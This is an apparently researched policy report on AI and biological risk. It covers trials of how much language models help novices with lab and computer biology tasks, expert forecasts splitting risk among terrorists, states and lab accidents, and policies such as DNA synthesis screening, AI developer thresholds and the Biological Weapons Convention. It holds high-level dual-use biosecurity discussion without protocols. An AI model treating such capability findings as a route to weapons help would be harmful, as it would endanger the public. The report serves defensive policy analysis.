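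One of the trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to get good help from the models. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have used images to work out what had gone wrong. But more practice might not have been enough, because in the one skill with enough successes to check, the people who used AI most did no better than the rest.

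### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

By 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. METR cites a result in which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Some readers of the trial concluded that novices lacked the tacit knowledge to benefit from this ability. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that at least partly supports the second group. The researchers read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks for one of the core skills, which begins with a planning step on a computer, where AI ought to be particularly useful.

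In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues checked each person's last attempt and found that 31 of the 60 had followed a plan that could not have worked. Many had hedged by requesting several alternatives and had then used the wrong ones, so the original analysis had made it look as if most of the failures happened during the lab work.

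| | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Participants who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have mastered this skill instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may have been more capable in general, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. The recount also uses only the last attempt, so someone who failed to carry out a good plan and then switched to a bad one would be counted as having failed because of planning.

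Hands-on work was still an obstacle, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. But the obstacle looks smaller after the recount, because much of what looked like missing tacit knowledge was incorrect information, which is much easier for AI developers to fix.

Nelly Mak also co-wrote SecureBio's article against the "tacit knowledge" barrier, so this reanalysis comes from one side of the dispute. It still supports an argument from the other side, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that beginners cannot tell whether a chatbot's advice is correct, because the trial's participants took bad plans into the laboratory without noticing. Newer models may weaken this protection, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They think a trial with newer models could find a larger benefit.

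### Much larger gains on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as the Active Site paper. Their participants solved difficult biology problems on a computer rather than in a laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly attempted one longer problem each, either with or without AI.

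| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Laboratory skills | Written and programming problems |
| Time allowed | Up to 156 hours in all | Up to 13 hours for the longest problems |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large improvement.

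Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The comparison somewhat favors the novices with AI, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The scores also don't show that the novices understood their answers.

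The two studies used roughly the same generation of AI models, so differences between the models cannot explain much of the contrast. The type of work probably explains more. A written task is finished once the answer is correct, but a participant in a laboratory still has to put the answer into practice, and one wrong answer early on can waste a week.

Some participants in both studies misjudged when to trust AI, but in opposite ways. On most of the computer tests, the best AI model alone scored higher than novices who used AI. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred to the models more tended to do better, so some people were overruling good advice. In the Active Site trial, many people followed bad advice, which beginners usually can't distinguish from good advice.

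One long problem in the computer study was an exception, with the AI group doing no better than the others (53.4% against 58.2%). The organisers had given everyone a published paper that contained the key information, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of AI lies in finding the right source. Errors in how the organisers set up the problem make the result less certain.

The models' safeguards did little to hold back the participants with AI, nearly 90% of whom gave no sign of difficulty with them. The models were from 2025, and developers have changed their safeguards since.

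### What the models of late 2026 can do

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four major new models while the participants were still at work. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR estimates for one well-known written benchmark. METR's author proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, to check whether the faster written tests still predict anything useful.

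The evidence on current models comes mostly from written tests and exercises, and it suggests that their knowledge is strong but their judgement is less impressive. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61% on the virology test that Zhang and colleagues used, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor on this test but lower on two others, and SecureBio saw no large jump in its biological abilities.

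A novice using a model that scores 61% might not match that score. In the 2025 study, people often got much less out of AI than it could produce alone.

In September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on abilities and risks released with the model, that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" to make a known weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it was somewhat uncertain about this. These are judgements about risk rather than results from laboratory trials with novices. Even with meaningful help, most people might still be unable to finish, as may have happened in the Active Site trial.

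Anthropic released the next version on 9 November. The public gets it as Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Tests of the underlying model's knowledge therefore overstate the help an ordinary user would get, unless the safeguards fail.

The system card for Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams that included specialists used the model on two research scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available. But no report has scored more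 than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

The quoted results include none from a group working without AI, so the time savings are based on estimates and the participants' own impressions. Mowshowitz agrees that this version is probably not a dangerous leap, but doubts that the exercise would reveal one in advance.

OpenAI's evaluators reached a similar conclusion about originality. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two leading experts in pandemic science who found the model weak at combining known ideas in creative ways. Another test in the system card measured how far the model could carry out several weeks of laboratory work on its own, in a simulation of an advanced automated facility. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

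Automation could matter more to novices than further improvements in written advice. In the Active Site trial, 17 people with a workable plan still failed to master the skill, and a machine that did the handling might have solved part of that problem. The machine would also have to deal with ambiguous results. In November, OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced 100 tasks to test whether AI can interpret the raw data that laboratories produce every day. OpenAI observes that existing tests rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may be tidier than what people see at the bench. However, a simulated facility with every resource available is far from anything a lone novice could use.

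### Should trials study novices or trained people?

Novices are useful subjects for a trial because they are easy to recruit and because an attack by someone with no training would be clear evidence that something had changed. But most novices would fail with or without AI, so a trial of them can miss a modest benefit, as this one may have done.

Trained people can make better use of AI because they can recognise a wrong answer, ask a sensible follow-up question and carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues give this as one possible reason why AI tools have sped up the work of trained researchers but did little for their own participants. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that changes devised by GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a standard laboratory method 79-fold. A novice who could not perform the original method would gain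 little from these changes.

A rough calculation from GovAI's inputs suggests that a modest boost from AI to 150,000 PhD biologists would add about as much risk as the same boost to the more than 200 million other people. If AI made only people without a biology PhD 1.42 times as likely to be able to make a virus, the number of people each year who would both try and be able to do it would rise by about 20%, leaving out operational success, as before. If AI gave the same boost only to the PhD biologists, the number would rise by about 22%.

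A large boost to the abilities of science and engineering graduates, however, would add more risk than any boost to those of PhD biologists. If an extra 10% of the graduates could make a virus, as in GovAI's AI scenario, the total would be about four and a half times as high, even if nobody became more willing to try. PhD biologists could not match that increase, because GovAI assumes that 20% of them already have the ability, so their contribution could rise at most fivefold. Trials of novices are therefore useful as a warning of a large jump, while trials of trained people would be more informative about the risk from smaller improvements. All of this depends on GovAI's uncertain figures for intent.

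AI can also help trained people by saving them time, even if it teaches them nothing new. Under GovAI's assumption about persistence, halving the length of a project doubles the share of would-be attackers who finish it. But AI mostly shortens reading and planning. If AI cut the planning in a 12-month project from six months to one, the project would still take seven months, and about 1.7 times as many people would finish it. The speed-up in Anthropic's exercise applied only to written work, so applying it to a whole project would be a mistake.

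METR's author considers trials with experts essential and wants researchers to start piloting them now, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the task is to produce something new, and the work itself could be dangerous. The lack of evidence on experts matters because Sandberg and Nelson's main result is that a deliberate catastrophe would likely come from a capable actor. Evidence is also lacking on people with some training, such as biology graduates with a year or two of lab work. They may have the most to gain from AI, since they know enough to catch many of its mistakes but not enough to manage alone.

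### None of the studies measured accidents

Hong and colleagues recorded who completed each skill, how long it took, how many attempts it needed and how far people got if they did not finish. They did not report how often people spilled something, broke a safety rule or exposed themselves to what they were handling. Zhang and colleagues' participants worked only on computers, so they could not have had a laboratory accident. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence on whether AI makes novices safer or more dangerous to themselves and others.

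Hong and colleagues divided four of the skills into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. If AI helps more people get halfway through a dangerous project without making them much better at completing it, failed attempts could become more common while successful attacks stay rare. The trial cannot show whether people halfway through a real project would have anything that could spread.

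AI could also make beginners safer by answering their questions about precautions when they would be embarrassed to ask someone or would not know whom to ask. How much this helps depends partly on whether they recognize when they need to ask. When participants in the computer study said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. AI also made participants more confident overall.

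A future trial could record minor lapses with little extra effort, since the participants would already be in a supervised laboratory. Infections are too rare to study this way. At the accident rate of the American institute discussed earlier, 153 people working 156 hours each would have about 0.1 infections in total. Even if novices had ten times that rate, a trial of this size would produce only about one infection. The participants had also completed safety training and worked in a proper laboratory, and someone working in secret at home would probably have neither.

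## Expert estimates of which actors carry the risk

Accident records, case histories and trials with novices each cover only some of the actors. To compare all of them, analysts have to rely on judgement, and a few have given numerical estimates. These estimates differ on whether terrorists, states or laboratories are the main danger, partly because they refer to disasters of very different sizes.

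### Terrorists come first for the worst catastrophes

The most explicit breakdown is in the Effective Altruism Forum post that blames leaks for most of the risk from state programmes. For catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity, the post attributes about 5% of the risk to accidents by well-meaning civilian scientists, 15% to states and 80% to non-state attackers. The breakdown leaves out AI systems that might act on their own.

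The author thinks that accidental or unauthorised release accounts for more than 80% of the state share, so accidents of both kinds come to at least:

5% + (0.8 × 15%) = 17%

That leaves at most 3% for deliberate use by a government. The 17% may be slightly too high for accidents alone, because a rogue officer could carry out an unauthorised release on purpose. The estimates also have wide ranges, 1–10% for civilian accidents and 5–25% for states, so the same sum could come to between 5% and 30%.

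The 80% for non-state attackers does not separate botched attempts from successful attacks. Accidents and botched attempts together would exceed half of the total only if botched attempts made up 33 of those 80 points, or about 41% of the non-state risk. There seems to be no published estimate of that share.

The author believes that limited technology is the main reason for bioterrorism's weak record, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The 80% is therefore largely a prediction about future technology. It is too high if most violent groups would keep choosing bombs even with better biological tools. The author says the numbers are rough, based more on intuition than on evidence, and should not be taken too literally.

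Millett and Snyder-Beattie also rated terrorism a greater risk than war, but by a much smaller margin. They estimated the annual risk of human extinction at 1.4 in a million from bioterrorism and 0.5 in a million from biological warfare. That ratio is about three to one, compared with at least 27 to one between non-state attacks and deliberate state use in the forum post. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past attacks and wars and did not account for technology that would give more people access to advanced weapons, which they considered the main source of future risk.

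Neither estimate shows which non-state attackers pose the most risk. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, even with AI available to both.

### States and laboratories at lower thresholds

The forecasting tournament of 2022 asked about three sources of risk separately. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median number of events that each group expected by 2050:

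| Event | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escape, over 1,000 deaths | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Non-state attack, over 1,000 deaths | 2 | 1 |
| State attack, over 1,000 deaths | 1.4 | 1 |
| Non-state attack, over 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.038 |
| State attack, over 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.15 |

Laboratory escapes make up about 13% of the events the experts expected at the lower threshold and 25% of those the superforecasters expected, though these shares are approximate because they come from adding up medians. At the higher threshold, the superforecasters expected about four times as many state attacks as non-state attacks, roughly the reverse of the forum post's ranking. Nobody forecast laboratory escapes with more than 100,000 deaths, so the tournament can't show whether accidents would outnumber attacks at that size.

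History may explain why forecasters rated states as such a high risk. Most started from confirmed cases, which included at least one of a state killing more than 1,000 people, in Japan's attacks on China, but none of a non-state attacker doing so. Many participants doubted that biological weapons were much use to anyone, though some thought a country without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent.

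Two other estimates give accidents a larger role. In a risk assessment for the US government, Gryphon Scientific judged deliberate misuse of research on potential pandemic pathogens to be about as serious a risk as accidents in it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took its figure for accidents in the United States, a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic each year. They doubled it to include misuse, then multiplied by four on the assumption that three quarters of such research happens elsewhere. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, half of it from accidents. Both estimates cover only this kind of research, and leave out state weapons programmes and terrorists who start from scratch.

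*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists Klotz's forecast of a 10% chance that an accidental release will cause a bird flu pandemic before 2043, or about 0.5% a year. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gave a lower figure, 0.3% a year, for all human-caused epidemics with 100,000 deaths. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless many of the pandemics Klotz has in mind would be mild.

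### What forecasters expect from AI

That 0.3% comes from the first of two surveys on AI by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. The survey's 46 experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 22 strong generalist forecasters also took part. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology and 78% had a doctorate.

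The institute then asked how different developments would change the risk in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers check orders and customers.

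Oddly, a high test score raised the estimate slightly more than a scenario where half of non-experts could make a virus. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken the test score as a sign that AI would also help skilled attackers. Either way, the figures are better evidence that experts expect AI to raise the risk several-fold than evidence of how much any one ability would add.

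Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' own answers, their median estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. But in the institute's second survey, which Parry and colleagues ran after that date, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were different people, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that people can draw a different conclusion from a result than they said they would.

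The second survey covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They first predicted how many novices would complete the core tasks in the Active Site trial, with and without AI. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

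Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, 30 did not change them and nine raised them.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a more alarming trial would imply. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, or roughly double. It makes sense for risk to rise more slowly than skill, because novices are only one source of outbreaks. Suppose that a part *n* of the 0.3% rises in proportion to novices' success, and the rest stays the same:

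5*n* + (0.3% − *n*) = 0.7%, so *n* = 0.1%

Novices would then account for about a third of the present risk, and skilled attackers, states and laboratory accidents for the other two thirds. The forecasters' answer for a tenfold uplift, 1.3%, gives almost the same value for *n*. The forecasters never stated this split, and some may have assumed that an AI model able to coach novices would also help trained attackers. If so, the novices' share is smaller.

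### Why the numbers differ

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on the size of the disaster. In a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, participants put the chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a million people before 2100 at 30%, the chance that one would kill more than a billion at 10%, and the chance that one would cause human extinction at 2%. A forecaster might also think terrorists are the most likely source of small attacks but not of large ones.

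Some thresholds for catastrophe also include financial losses. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated several dangers, including "weapons & cyberattacks", as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, even with practical safeguards. A 10% chance spread evenly over five years is about 2% a year, seven times the biosecurity experts' figure. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone.

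| Estimate | Date | Threshold | Time span | Result | Treatment of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum post | 2025 or later | A substantial fraction of humanity dies | None given | Non-state 80%, states 15%, civilian accidents 5% | Civilian accidents separate; leaks from weapons programmes count under states |
| *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* | 2022 | 1,000 deaths | To 2050 | Superforecasters: 1 non-state attack, 1 state attack, 0.68 laboratory escapes | Laboratory escapes, weighted by how likely each one is |
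| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | 2025 | 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% | No split by actor |
| Parry and colleagues | After August 2025 | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | 2028 | 0.3%, later 0.2% | Included with attacks |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 2017 | A global pandemic | One year | 0.016% to 0.8% | Half the total; one kind of research only |
| Klotz | By 2023 | A bird flu pandemic | To 2043 | 10% | Accidents only |
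| GovAI | 2025 | Over 10,000 deaths | One year | 0.15% | Left out; lone attackers only |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 2025–2030 | Over 10% | No separate figure; weapons and cyberattacks together |

Definitions of an accident matter almost as much. The forum post counts a leak from a weapons programme as part of the state share, but the tournament's forecasters could reasonably have counted it as a laboratory escape. The tournament also allowed for doubt about a disease's origin. If a panel of experts later gave an outbreak a 30% chance of having escaped from a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event.

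Under this rule, COVID-19 would count as at most about a quarter of a laboratory escape, going by Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), in which more than 50 superforecasters collectively put the chance of a natural origin at 74%. Someone who is sure the pandemic was natural has a much shorter list of deadly accidents to extrapolate from than someone who is sure it was not.

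The estimates also depend on which experts are asked. Only 14 biorisk experts took part in the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. People who choose to study existential risk may be more worried about it than other biologists are. At the end of the tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%.

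### Can anyone check these forecasts?

Forecasts of rare events are very hard to prove wrong because a few decades without one provide little evidence about the true risk. About 190 years would have to pass without an epidemic before the evidence favoured an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by ten to one, and the risk would have changed by then.

After the death at the Russian plague institute in October 2026, a team of superforecasters called Sentinel gave a 0.7% chance, with a range of 0.1% to 2%, that plague would kill more than 1,000 people worldwide within a year (reported in Alexander 2026, *Top Forecasters On The Plague*). Even a forecast with a deadline may teach us little, because if no such outbreak happens, we won't be able to tell which number in Sentinel's range was most accurate.

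For biological attacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the numbers at each step as "structured expert priors", meaning organised expert opinion, because there are no past catastrophes to test them against. Questioning experts more carefully can make their estimates more precise without making them more accurate. Estimates of cyberattack risk, by contrast, can draw on records of real breaches.

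Vague wording adds to the problem, as an older survey shows. In 2005, experts polled for the US senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, according to GovAI. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in bombs in 2006 and 2007, so in a loose sense such an attack happened, but it was far smaller than the disaster many readers would have imagined. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) devoted part of a review to the survey's "uses and abuses".

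A good forecasting record on other questions is only limited evidence of accuracy about catastrophic risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on events a few months or years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that AI models now match them on one benchmark of such questions. But four leading models gave a median estimate of 8.5% for the chance that a catastrophe of any kind kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, twice the 4.2% that human experts had given. Neither group's record shows which estimate is more accurate.

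Agreement between estimates can also mislead, partly because the same small community produced much of this evidence. GovAI's reviewers put the risk from lone attackers at 0.1% a year, the same as the novices' part of the risk in the calculation above. But Righetti worked on both GovAI's model and the Active Site trial and co-wrote the first of the institute's two AI surveys, and the institute helped GovAI run its review. In the second AI survey, the range of answers narrowed after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, which could reflect either learning or deference.

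Before that, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found people at its biosecurity workshop more aware of the uncertainty about states, accidents and terrorists than they had been two years earlier. The forum post's ratio of 80 to 17 between non-state attackers and accidents is small compared with that 200-fold difference. The ratio is one informed person's estimate. It gives some reason to worry more about attackers than accidents when a large part of humanity is at stake, but it doesn't rule out the opposite order.

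## How policy divides its effort

Governments and companies have to choose safeguards before experts agree on who poses the most risk, and nearly every safeguard works better against some actors than others. Screening DNA orders may stop a beginner, but not a government with its own laboratories. The threat of retaliation may deter that government, but it can't keep a technician who doesn't know he is infected from spreading the disease.

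| Measure | Works mainly against | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening and AI safeguards | Novices and small groups | States with their own experts and facilities |
| The Biological Weapons Convention, intelligence and deterrence | States; intelligence also helps against groups | Laboratory accidents |
| Laboratory safety rules and limits on risky research | Accidents, and some insiders | Anyone working in secret |
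| Detection, vaccines and protective equipment | Any disease that spreads | Attacks that do most of their harm at once |

### Synthesis screening

In synthesis screening, the supplier checks whether the ordered DNA matches that of a dangerous organism, and whether the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for it. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009, when they formed an industry consortium.

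In the United States, federal rules on buying synthetic DNA apply through research grants. A 2024 framework told scientists with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The new policy took much longer, and Newsroom America still listed it as news on 23 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable for federally funded science. Only Congress can extend it to everyone else, and the text of a suitable law already exists.

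That gap matters a lot for novices, because a malicious beginner is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy may still affect him indirectly. A supplier that wants universities as customers has to screen, and may find it simpler to screen every order than to keep two systems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects a similar effect abroad, where suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to Americans. Suppliers without these customers, however, lack that incentive.

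Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to check both orders and customers, but it did not make the checks compulsory. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. Hopkins also mentions an initiative in New Zealand.

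Screening has unusually broad support. Hopkins finds that both American parties favour it on national security grounds and that much of the industry wants it required by law, because firms that pay for screening now compete with firms that don't. The main obstacles she identifies are a gridlocked Congress and the risk that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. In 2026 the heads of rival AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed an open letter asking Congress to regulate sellers of synthetic DNA, as Robert Hart of The Verge reported. AI companies have an interest in putting the safeguard in another industry, but their proposal has merit because a DNA supplier can stop an order no matter where the customer got advice.

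Most screening compares orders with a list of known threats. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough once new organisms become relatively easy to design. In one published test, screening tools failed to flag some AI-designed sequences reliably, and the researchers then patched the gap. Updating lists helps against people who want a known pathogen, which Batalis thought naive users were more likely to want. So the weakness CSIS describes matters most for experts, whom screening was already less likely to stop.

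### Rules for amateur laboratories

Laws on amateur biology differ widely between countries. Germany allows genetic engineering only in registered or licensed facilities, and its consumer protection office warned hobbyists in 2017 that they could face fines of up to €50,000 for doing it at home. The United States has no general licence for home biology. Its rules on listed dangerous agents apply to everyone, but many other safety requirements are conditions of federal grants, which hobbyists don't have.

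A licensing system works only on people who apply for a licence. It would probably improve safety in community laboratories, most of which already have their own rules, but it would do little about people who hide their work, as the Reedley case showed.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a set of proposals published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, would apply safety requirements to every laboratory, with stricter rules for riskier work. This includes "cloud labs", which carry out experiments for customers who never enter the building. These labs could give an unskilled customer the use of skilled staff or robots, but they also allow someone to check what the customer is doing. The Belfer Center also wants makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers, which produce DNA on the buyer's premises, to verify their customers and design the machines to block dangerous sequences. Otherwise, the spread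 of these machines would gradually undo the screening of DNA orders.

### The thresholds of three AI developers

AI companies have published thresholds at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The companies revise these documents often, so each entry below has a date.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
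| Anthropic (September 2026) | Help for someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Help for a novice with a basic relevant technical background to create a known threat | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or AI that completes the work without people |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | None |

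Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all start with weak actors, but Anthropic and OpenAI define them by training and Google DeepMind by resources. A wealthy person who knows no biology might count as a novice for OpenAI but not as a low-resourced actor for Google DeepMind. The reverse would be true of a doctoral student with no money.

None of these thresholds mentions states. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 did include one for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", but its 2026 assessment refers to scarce expertise instead. That may be more practical, since a company can test whether a model performs like a leading virologist more easily than it can guess what a secret government programme lacks. But the new wording makes it harder to tell how much attention the company gives to states. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's five misuse cases had links to state research,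 and Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that the users had hidden their countries. Companies therefore face scientists as well as the novices they mainly designed their safeguards to stop.

The companies have also acted without waiting for proof that novices could use their models to make a weapon. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several developers added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. The Active Site trial did not rule it out either. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how often the filters obstruct legitimate scientists, who are nearly all of the people asking advanced biology questions.

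None of the thresholds covers accidents. A filter might still prevent one by stopping a careless but well-meaning person from starting something dangerous. But it might block a safety question from someone who has already started.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a discussion in which some participants were concerned that chatbots would widen the pool of people able to do harm, while others thought that specialised design tools would extend what sophisticated actors could do. It concluded that a single set of rules would not suit both problems. Chatbot refusals address the wider pool. For design tools, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes the RAND researcher Steph Guerra, who favours tiered access to the biological data that would be most useful for misuse, so that legitimate scientists can still get it. Many of those tools and datasets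 come from universities and are free to download, so restrictions would reduce access for the scientists who use them now.

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi says he thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough and asks for clear triggers that would commit people to act before a crisis. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for repeated trials of how much AI helps, measured against meaningful baselines. The two proposals depend on each other. A trigger such as "significant help to novices" can't bind anyone until there is an agreed way to measure the help, and a trial that takes more than a year produces results too late to prompt much action.

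### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and obliges members to prohibit them at home. It therefore formally covers amateurs and terrorist groups, but only through national laws and police forces. A separate 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to keep such weapons from terrorists.

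The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Governments negotiated a system of declarations and visits during the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Supporters of verification reply that inspections are useful even if they miss some violations, because they make a large programme harder to hide. Both arguments have some force. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look much alike, and a small programme could fit into an ordinary research building. But the Soviet programme occupied dozens of sites, and regular visits would at least have forced it to maintain many cover stories.

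A working group has been discussing how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention since the end of 2022. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI might help analysts sift trade records, publications and satellite images, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect a site.

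Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council about a suspected violation, but Russia, China and the United States all have vetoes there, and each has been accused by at least one of the others. Graham and colleagues report that participants at the Livermore biosecurity workshop in March 2026 judged the convention incapable of dealing with suspicions about its most powerful members. They call it a solution to a twentieth-century problem, and would keep it while adding other arrangements, starting with a trade association for biotechnology companies. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* argues that the convention predates current AI and is poorly suited to the risks AI poses.

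The treaty is probably valuable mostly for the norm against biological weapons. The norm lets governments condemn these weapons without first arguing that they are wrong. It also means that a government that wants them has to work in secret, which made the Soviet and other programmes slower and less efficient. Secrecy also makes leaks harder to investigate, as it did after the leak at Sverdlovsk.

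### Intelligence, attribution and deterrence

Without inspections, governments rely on intelligence to learn what other states are doing. Their record is poor, as the Soviet programme showed. Proposals republished by The Republic of Agora (2026) include a new unit for biological threats in the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. Better organisation could help, but the underlying problem is that weapons research looks so much like defensive research.

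A government may be deterred from an attack because it expects punishment or because it expects the attack to fail. Punishment depends on attribution, the ability to work out who was responsible. According to Graham and colleagues, it is widely expected that anyone who used biological weapons would do so covertly, which makes quick detection and attribution central to deterring them.

The Belfer Center would expand a research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering into a national attribution service. It also proposes a reference library of the characteristic traces left by laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. The library could help with accidents too, because laboratory directors would have more reason to prevent a leak, and less hope of concealing it, if it could be traced to its source. Governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19 after nearly seven years,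 which shows the limits of attribution. Investigators can learn little from genetic traces about an unmodified natural virus, and a government that controls the early evidence can withhold it.

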